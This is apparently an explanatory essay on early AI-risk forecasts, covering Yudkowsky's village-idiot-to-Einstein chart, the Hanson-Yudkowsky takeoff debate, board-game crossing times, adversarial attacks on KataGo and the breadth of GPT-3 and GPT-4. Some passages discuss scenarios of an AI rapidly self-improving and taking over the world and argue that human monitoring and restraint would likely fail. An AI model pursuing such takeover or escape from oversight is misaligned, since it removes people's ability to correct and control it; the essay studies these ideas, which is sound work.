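# The predicted narrow range of human intelligence and the uneven abilities of real AI models

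## What early AI-risk writers predicted about human-level AI

Human-level artificial intelligence usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Between about 2000 and 2015, before anyone had built a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce text), a small group of writers tried to predict what would happen when such a machine arrived. The most influential were Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the ideas to a wide audience.

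Early AI-risk writers held what is called the classical theory of advanced AI. According to this theory, the range of human intelligence, from the least able person to the most able, is narrow on the scale of possible minds, even though people differ a great deal by everyday standards. AI would spend a long time below the human range, pass through it quickly, and then be better than people at nearly everything. Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared that nobody would be able to control such a machine, and the speed with which they expected it to arrive was a large part of their case for worrying early.

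### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, published on 23 May 2008, includes a chart he often drew in lectures on the subject. The chart has two horizontal lines. The first runs from the "village idiot" on the left to Einstein on the right. Yudkowsky wrote that this is the scale of everyday life, since people deal socially only with other people. The second line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein next to each other, still near the left, and then continues to the right. Yudkowsky filled the rest of that line with science-fiction creatures such as the Jupiter Brain, a planet-sized computer.

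He put the two men side by side because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He called any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks" and argued that the difference in brain design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far greater.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that it looked wrong to him because he thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, because he had read about Jupiter Brains at twelve. He admitted in the same passage that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

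The dispute is hard to settle because the chart has no labelled axis. If the line measures brain anatomy, the two men are close together, but so are Einstein and a mouse, because a mouse has the same three brain parts. A reader raised this objection on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky was writing at the time.

If the line measures achievement, Hofstadter has a good case. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, collects some of the evidence. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts cautions that such gaps may reflect training and motivation as well as general ability.

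A forecast about AI also needs a scale for how much work it takes to build a machine at each level of intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander came close to supplying one in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), where he imagined a "zoological IQ" that would reflect the evolutionary work behind each level of intelligence and the complexity of the brain. Nematode worms might score 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. The scores are illustrative, but the scale defines what the gaps between them represent.

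### Four claims in one picture

Readers of the chart could take it to support at least four claims, and discussions of AI risk often ran them together.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Headroom claim | Intelligence far greater than any human's is possible. |
| Narrow-band claim | Human minds differ little from one another compared with the space of possible minds. |
| Fast-crossing claim | AI will pass through the human range in a short calendar time. |
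| Generality claim | A capable AI will be capable across most domains, because one general ability underlies them. |

The headroom claim has the best support. Human neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, as Yudkowsky often pointed out, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. Alexander added that the birth canal limits the size of a human head, a constraint computers don't have. These facts don't show that the human range is narrow, because a machine could far surpass Einstein even if Einstein far surpassed the village idiot. To conclude that the range is narrow, one must also know that the room above Einstein is large compared with the gap between the two men, on the same measure. The chart also shows that gap as small compared with the distance from chimpanzee to human, a comparison the headroom claim doesn't address.

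A narrow range of human intelligence also doesn't guarantee that AI will cross it quickly. Two brain designs can be similar, yet engineers can take decades to find the step from one to the other. The argument for a fast crossing needs the unstated premise that small differences in brain design take little engineering effort to bridge, so that a developer who can build the worse of two nearly identical brains can soon build the better one.

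A further premise is that the AI gets its results from a single broad ability. A program might go from beginner to champion at one game in an afternoon and be useless at everything else. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. In his example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. The definition sets out what would count as intelligence in a machine, but it doesn't settle whether developers would reach human-level results through one broad ability or by accumulating separate skills.

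### From similar brains to a fast crossing

Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) clearly sets out, and then rejects, the argument that AI will pass quickly through the range of human intelligence because that range is narrow. According to this argument, the brains of the slowest and the sharpest humans are almost identical, so tiny design changes are enough to get from one to the other. AI development should therefore cross the same range "in a blink". AI would not spend years being employable but limited, and it would be superhuman before anyone noticed that it was nearly human.

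Evolution offered another argument for a fast crossing of the human range. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky observed that chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA and much of the large-scale structure of the human brain, but nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Small changes to a brain can evidently have enormous effects. Alexander made the same point by noting that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, while only some tens of thousands of years separate the spears from nuclear weapons. He guessed that the hard design work lies well below the human level, and that progress from a cow-level AI onwards might be a matter of simulating more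 neurons.

The two comparisons are in tension. The chart places the village idiot beside Einstein on the reasoning that similar brains mean similar minds, but the chimpanzee comparison assumes that similar brains can produce very different results. Anyone who accepts the chimpanzee argument has no reason to think that Einstein and the village idiot have similar abilities. This leaves only a claim about effort, that a small change in design anywhere on the scale may greatly increase ability.

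Grace disputes that claim. She argues that the smartest humans may simply be better copies of the same design as everyone else. She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds, with some barely moving because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. An amateur who builds a car from scratch and almost matches the slowest of them would be wrong to conclude that his car will soon be as fast as the others. The slow rocket car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one and needs only an afternoon of repairs, while the amateur's car contains none of that work. Similarly, a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but AI did not get close to the abilities of living people when it surpassed those of the dead long ago.

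Grace's other argument comes from genetics. New harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them at some rate, so the population always carries some of them. People would therefore differ in intelligence however easy or hard it was to improve on the human design. As AI Impacts put it, "You can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece", but this is not evidence of how hard the machine was to design or how to make it better. Grace allowed that the spread in intelligence among people would be some evidence of how hard it is to design a slightly smarter human if that difficulty were closely related to the harm a typical mutation does.

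Grace's reply removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. For evidence of a slow crossing, AI Impacts looked at games, where programs had mostly taken decades to go from weak to world-class play. Grace's argument also doesn't rebut the chimpanzee comparison, because the difference between chimpanzees and humans came from selection, not damage. But that comparison assumes that engineers will quickly find the changes that evolution found quickly. Yudkowsky himself called his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified".

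### AI that improves AI

AI could also cross the human range quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This argument does not depend on human brains being similar, and Grace's objections do not apply to it.

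Yudkowsky turned Good's argument into a question about returns on investment. He asked how much thinking ability an AI would gain by working to make itself smarter, and how much more it could then gain by putting that new ability to the same use. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. A chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. In the first man-made critical reaction, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on the length of each cycle as well as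 on k, and an AI that can rewrite its own software has a much shorter cycle than one that must wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky sketched three regimes:

- **k below 1, the "intelligence fizzle".** Good ideas run out faster than the AI gets better at finding them. In his example an effort of w yields an improvement of only log(w), and the AI adds each gain to the effort for the next round. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.908, the second 6.915, and the third is the same as the second to three decimal places.
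- **k slightly above 1, the "intelligence combustion".** AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and the economy gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had calculated that a world economy with machine workers might double in size every month to every year.
- **Prompt k far above 1, the "intelligence explosion".** A single AI rewrites its software or gets hold of far more hardware, in cycles short enough that people cannot keep up. It solves hard scientific problems and builds new technology with the answers.

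Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion. He argued that humans have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to build bigger brains or faster neurons, and that an AI could do the equivalent. But he did not measure k, and he presented its value as an open problem. Researchers are still working on it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes an empirical case that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

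Bostrom put the same question into a formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on his book, gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays at a constant value R. Then dI/dt = cI/R for some constant c, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. While recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. The formula therefore allows almost any speed of growth, so the argument has to be about recalcitrance.

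Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he urged readers to take moderate and fast ones seriously.

Takeoff in this sense differs from crossing time, which is the calendar time between the first AI at a stated low human level and the first above the best humans in a given task. Bostrom measures takeoff from human level to far above it. The difference matters for the question of how good an AI must be before it can speed up its own development. If it has to match a strong human researcher, people must first bring it through most of the human range by ordinary work, and any intelligence explosion comes after the crossing. Yudkowsky put the critical point lower, at or probably well before a mind slightly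 beyond human level that could write its own textbooks on AI. The lower that point is, the more of the human range an AI could cross through recursive self-improvement.

### How fast is fast?

On 1 December 2008, in the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that a fast rise would happen on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The AI would then be able to quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. The slang for such an event was "foom".

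Yudkowsky allowed for a longer timeline when challenged. Hanson summarized his claim as an AI growing in roughly a week from unimportant to powerful enough to take over the world, which Hanson estimated as a gain of more than twenty orders of magnitude in capability. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He would expect the AI to take "some number of years" to reach a critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. On 11 December he added that his argument would still hold if the foom lasted two years, because human units of time look arbitrary next to a computer's clock speed. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> serial steps in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He regarded that whole range as a narrow window, although a century is about five thousand weeks long.

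The prediction has a bold form, in which the whole rise takes weeks or less, and a cautious form, in which an unspecified number of years of ordinary progress is followed by a burst of up to two years. A crossing that took several years would refute the bold form but might be consistent with the cautious one.

Alexander's description of a "hard takeoff" fits the bold form of the prediction. In it, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, and has begun to build a ring around the sun. He offered this as a definition rather than a forecast, but he did argue that a hard takeoff was a real possibility.

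### Hanson's many tools

Hanson doubted that there was any master insight for an AI to find. In the debate he defended Cyc, a project in which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his staff entered everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI researchers overrate architecture, the general design of a mind, and that programs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible. If knowledge matters more than architecture, an AI cannot leap ahead by redesigning itself.

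In a 2010 post, Robin Hanson compared minds to cities. He argued that New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how its parts fit together, yet nobody fears that a genius will discover a theory of cities and use it to build one that conquers the world. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and Hanson expected minds to improve in the same gradual way. As a historical example, he cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools partly to help build better tools. The team was far ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

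Hanson summarized this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), saying that the key to intelligence is to have many tools, none of them fully general. He explained the difference between humans and chimpanzees in the same way. As he read the research, several modest improvements to the brain gave humans language and culture, without a clear change in its architecture. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but he based that forecast mostly on the slow pace of earlier progress, so someone could accept the many-tools view and reject the forecast.

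Yudkowsky dismissed the AI program Cyc, arguing that replacing every English word in it with a meaningless symbol would leave almost nothing that the program could be said to know. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin any human conversation. Yudkowsky saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things rather than knowing many facts. He thought it depended mostly on architecture, which in turn depended on a few deep insights.

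The two sides disagreed mainly about how far a mind reduces to general principles. If it reduces a long way, a developer who finds the principles gets competence in most fields at about the same time, and the generality claim holds. If it hardly reduces, abilities should arrive one by one, from many developers, with large gaps between the strong and the weak ones. Hanson noted that people in the 1960s had expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, because they did not appreciate how many kinds of problem there are.

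### Why the speed mattered for safety

Crossing time determines how long people will have AI that is already useful but not yet dangerous. During that period, researchers can study and correct failures in real systems, and governments can respond to what they see. Alexander argued that a hard takeoff would almost eliminate this period. Developers could test a cow-level AI carefully and still learn little about how its superhuman successor would behave, because the successor would have many more ways to cause trouble. Yudkowsky likewise concluded that plans that rely on humans to watch an AI and restrain it when it misbehaves would probably fail. Hanson remarked that, in the two-year version, if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

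### Jagged profiles

"Jagged", the usual word for AI's uneven abilities, is newer than this debate. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and others published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The model helped them on a range of ordinary consulting tasks, but they did worse with it than without it on a task the researchers had chosen because it lay beyond the model's abilities. The limit of those abilities was "jagged" because tasks that seemed equally hard to a person could fall on either side of it. A jagged profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. Earlier writers knew about such patterns in simple machines. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Bostrom observed that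 bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators are better at arithmetic, and he distinguished such narrow abilities from general intelligence. Yudkowsky's definition requires breadth but not evenness, so a general AI with a few odd weaknesses would not contradict it. A model that did expert work in many fields but failed at things most people find easy would be much harder to reconcile with the idea that a single ability underlies performance on all these tasks.

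## How long programs took to pass from beginner to champion in board games

Board games offer the longest record for checking the claim that AI crosses the human range quickly. People have written programs to play them since the early 1950s, and serious players have ratings that run from novice to world champion, so researchers can estimate when programs entered the human range and when they left it. AI Impacts did this for several games and found that the crossing took decades.

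| Game | Program at beginner level | Program level with or above the best humans | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 (Rybka 1.2) | about 49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956 (Arthur Samuel's program) | 1994 (Chinook) | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 (AlphaGo) | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | not by 2019 | over 20 years |

For chess, the end date is more certain than the start date. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a diagram in which the roboticist Hans Moravec rated a 1957 program at about 800 on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess, without naming a source. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, and no human had ever been above 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but a win in one short match doesn't establish a higher rating. An earlier AI Impacts estimate covered only the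 range from 1300 to 2800 and still came to roughly forty years. Some of the delay came after programs had passed average players. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list began in 1984 with a program rated 1631, a little above an average player, and no program on the list passed the best humans until 2005.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts its count from a program that Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. The span is about forty years if the count starts from a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur. In 1994 Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook therefore took the title after matching the best human but not beating him.

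*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on a Go programmer's informed guesses for the early years, because the first programs seldom entered tournaments. A graph Grace published in 2013 already showed programs taking about 25 years to cross most of the range from beginner to champion. Programs reached the top of the range in May 2017, when AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

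Korzekwa (2020) gave a figure of about 21 years for the computer strategy game StarCraft, basing the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. This is only a lower bound, because the end point was DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat a strong professional in 2018 but was not better than every human. The following year, it ranked in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, recounts complaints from many observers that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person.

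AI Impacts also looked at the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs, but those data don't show how long programs took to cross the human range. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives "around ten years" for progress between 1996 and 2016, but the 1996 program was already close to expert level.

The first complete chess program seems to have played at beginner level from the start, so chess programs spent almost no time below the human range and half a century within it. Draughts programs took about five years to reach beginner level, and Go programs took at most nineteen. In this respect the games reverse the classical picture, in which AI takes a long time to reach the level of a village idiot and then soon reaches Einstein's.

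### What an Elo gap measures

Elo ratings predict results. Suppose a player's rating is d points above an opponent's. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.91, about ten times the opponent's, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

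An average chess player has a rating of about 1500. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014, and the best chess program was rated 3558 in July 2020. Carlsen's rating is 1,382 points above the average player's, so the average player would score about one point in 2,850 games against him. The program's rating is 676 points above Carlsen's, so he would score about one point in 50 games against it.

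In Elo points, the gap between the average player and Carlsen is twice the gap between Carlsen and the engine. Measured by scoring ratios, roughly 2,850 to 1 and 49 to 1, it is 58 times as large. Elo points are better for a chart like Yudkowsky's, which compares gaps along a line, because they can be added, whereas ratios have to be multiplied. In Elo points, the human range in chess, from a beginner at 800 to Carlsen, is about three times as wide as the lead engines had over him by 2020. That lead may still grow, since AI Impacts knows of no upper limit to chess performance.

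Neither gap measures intelligence. A rating sums up results against other chess players, and it reflects practice and memorised openings as well as talent. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of them. Engines mostly play one another, so their ratings are only loosely comparable to human ones. How far a program can surpass the best humans also depends on the game. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved that perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw, so no machine, however intelligent, can beat a player who makes no mistakes.

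### Thirty years or six months

Scott Alexander once used Go as evidence that programs pass through the human range quickly. In 1997 the program Handtalk won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had let it start with eleven extra stones on the board. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional on equal terms. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Alexander concluded that Go programs had gone from worse than a child playing under a heavy handicap to better than anyone in twenty years, and from never having beaten a professional to champion in six months.

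Both figures for Go are right, but the six months cover only the top of the human range, from the weaker professionals to the best. The fast-crossing claim is about the whole range, which took over thirty years. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* was similar. AI took two or three years to get from the level of the lesser champions to beating the greatest of them in 2011, but AI Impacts guessed that the full range would have taken at least a decade. The short window still matters to anyone counting on a warning, because little in the decades of gradual progress in Go suggested how abruptly programs would pass the best professionals.

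AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, crossed the whole human range of skill in under three days of a single training run, though its design had taken researchers decades to reach. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had studied human games, but this one learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. After three days it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The finished program won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, a lead of about 360 points by the Elo formula.

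Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of his debate with Hanson, because a simple architecture had surpassed what people had learned about Go over centuries, without using human examples. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow problem, and that success at it is little evidence of whether a single project could acquire the many different abilities a powerful general AI would need.

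Yudkowsky had a point about simplicity. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes even the original AlphaGo as a combination of fairly standard parts, most of them familiar to the students in Dean's reinforcement learning class at Cornell. AlphaGo Zero also showed that a beginner and a champion can be the same program at different stages of training. If the first AI to reach a low human level in some task can keep learning this way, it may cross the human range very quickly. The Go programs of the 1980s could not keep learning this way, and programmers had to replace them with new designs several times before one reached champion level. AlphaGo Zero's speed did not answer Hanson, however, because the program could only play Go.

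### Why the human range might be so wide

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, published on Slate Star Codex a few months before AlphaGo Zero, Alexander tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's chart, which he had found very convincing, with the crossing times, which he also found convincing. He considered several explanations, starting with Grace's argument about harmful mutations. He thought it didn't explain the main puzzle, since the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed far greater than that between an average person and Einstein.

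Another possibility was that human brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander imagined a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of *Minecraft* blocks that performs a couple of operations per second. Bad chess players may be using their brains in the same roundabout way, while good ones use more of the brain's real power. This would explain why the worst human players are about as bad as possible, and why the first chess program already played as well as they did. But Alexander noticed that self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck between the worst and the best human drivers, even though driving relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved for.

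Alexander also considered whether programs only appear to spend a long time at human level because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Long after Deep Blue's victory, people could still beat computers with special "anti-computer" strategies, and a human and a computer together could beat either alone. Alexander accepted this but found it odd that the average of a program's abilities so often fell within the human range. One of his readers suggested a selection effect, in which people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, and so leave out tasks like adding up a spreadsheet.

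He thought the data best fitted the explanation that the human range really is immense. His "zoological IQ" scale had once put chimpanzees just below humans. He redrew it with mice at 10, chimpanzees at 20, the village idiot at 50, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. If an AI project reached the chimpanzee level in five years and kept up the same pace, it would need another seven or eight years to reach the village idiot and a further 37 to reach Einstein, which is close to what happened in chess and draughts.

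Alexander did not find this wholly reassuring. He argued that if evolution produced such a huge range of ability so soon after chimpanzees, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. He admitted that AI progress so far did not look like that, because every better chess engine had taken a lot of work.

### Are games a fair test?

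Those who expect AI to cross the human range quickly can object that people built most game programs by hand, so the pace reflects how quickly programmers had ideas and chips improved, and has little to do with how much human minds differ. The history of chess supports this. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of the engine Stockfish and attributes 30–50% of the progress in computer chess to faster hardware and the rest to better algorithms. One of Alexander's readers added that older engines tried every possible sequence of moves. The number of sequences multiplies with each extra move, so exponential growth in computing power let these engines look only a little further ahead each year.

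Programs that learn from data have sometimes crossed part of the range faster. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. That range is much narrower than the one from beginner to champion, but this result and AlphaGo Zero's are good reason not to assume that other kinds of AI will also take forty years. AI Impacts cautioned that its crossing times would be less informative if future progress happened very differently, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

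A second, valid objection is that games are too narrow to test the generality claim. A chess engine has no general ability, so we can't infer from its history how fast a general AI would improve. But the argument from similar brains was not limited to general AI, so it should apply to chess as well, and programs did not make the fast crossing it implies in any of the four games.

### A blind spot in KataGo

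Go programs also turned out to have a serious weakness. KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it, using about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The second program places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then slowly surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or two before it loses the whole ring.

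The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. The results form a circle, since professionals beat amateurs and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings can't describe this circle because they rank all players on a single scale.

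Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, also learned the trick from the attacker's games and won over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* warns that most people could not copy Pelrine, because the method requires the skill of a strong amateur.

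Without the trick, the best human needs a handicap to beat KataGo. In July 2026 the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

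KataGo's developers began to patch the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against a patched version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- **More practice on known attacks.** A new attacker won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even with 65,536 positions per move.
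- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final attacker won 42% of games at the same setting. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096.
- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues built a new Go program on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network. It lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it.

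The defences made attacks harder, and protecting a program against any one fixed attack proved easy. But a small change to the shape of the ring, which would make no real difference to a human player, was often enough to defeat the program again. KataGo's abilities are therefore uneven even within a single skill. It plays normal Go better than any human but is worse than a novice at recognising that a ring of stones is in danger. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because practising only against a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that neither copy can judge well.

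## GPT-3 and GPT-4 as single models that span many subjects

Language models are a better test of the generality claim than game programs were, because one model can answer questions about law, chemistry and poetry even though nobody built it for any of them.

This breadth comes from pretraining, in which a model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible token. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

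The same penalty applies to every kind of text. A model can reduce it on a chemistry textbook by learning some chemistry, on a detective story by keeping track of who was in the room, and on a computer program by learning the programming language. Developers don't have to decide which subjects to teach, because the text already contains them.

### Tasks posed in the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first model to show how widely a single model could range across subjects. It had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). About four-fifths of the training mix was web pages, and the rest was books and English Wikipedia.

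Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it for each task by training it further on thousands of examples or more. GPT-3's users could instead describe the task in the prompt, the text they typed in. In a "few-shot" prompt, they gave the model solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its weights.

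One of the tests, LAMBADA, requires a model to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76% right without examples, partly because nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer had to be a single word. With a few fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt, it got 86%, against a previous record of 68%. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, it scored 71%, ahead of a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. Specialized models still did better on some other tests, such as Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which GPT-3 scored 30% and a smaller model fine-tuned for question answering scored 37%.

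### GPT-4's exam results

Three years later, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a range of exams written for people. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company did not train the model specifically for these exams. If the model had seen some of an exam's questions in training, OpenAI also scored the exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

| Exam | GPT-4's estimated percentile among human candidates |
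|---|---|
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 99th–100th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admissions) | 99th |
| LSAT (law school admissions) | 88th |
| GRE Quantitative | 80th |
| GRE Writing | 54th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school course) | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th |

GPT-4 correctly answered 86% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Most of this ability came from pretraining, since the model did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after OpenAI trained it to be a helpful assistant.

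GPT-4's best-known result, a score around the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, overstated its performance. Martínez (2024) showed in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the comparison group contained many people who had already failed once. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays, it was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. GPT-4 was still a single program that could perform comparably to law graduates and olympiad biologists, but its results varied widely across subjects. OpenAI had accurately predicted its average next-token prediction loss from much smaller models, but found some abilities hard to predict.

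Leading models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, each use one set of weights to write software, work on research mathematics, interpret images and draft business documents. Competition mathematics and programming, where GPT-4 was weak, are now among their strengths.

### Breadth, transfer and a learning core

The generality claim combines three ideas that can come apart:

- **Breadth.** One system is competent in many subjects.
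- **Transfer.** Skill gained in one domain improves performance in others.
- **A learning core.** The system can master a new domain without large amounts of data from it.

A school leaver with good marks in ten subjects has breadth, but the marks don't measure whether studying physics helped with history or how quickly the same person would learn accountancy. The engineer in Yudkowsky's honeycomb dam example has breadth, applies knowledge from one subject to another, and learns new subjects quickly.

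GPT-3 and GPT-4 settled the question of breadth in favour of the classical theory. Hanson, who held the many-tools view, told AI Impacts in 2019 that most of the value in industry, education and academic work lies in specific tools, and that he saw little reason for intelligence to be an exception. He said that single innovations with a large effect on a system's performance could change his mind. Pretraining is a strong candidate for such an innovation, since it replaced separately built programs for translation, summarising and answering questions. However, it developed gradually. In the few years before GPT-3, the largest models of its type grew from 100 million weights to 17 billion in half a dozen steps, and each step brought some improvement.

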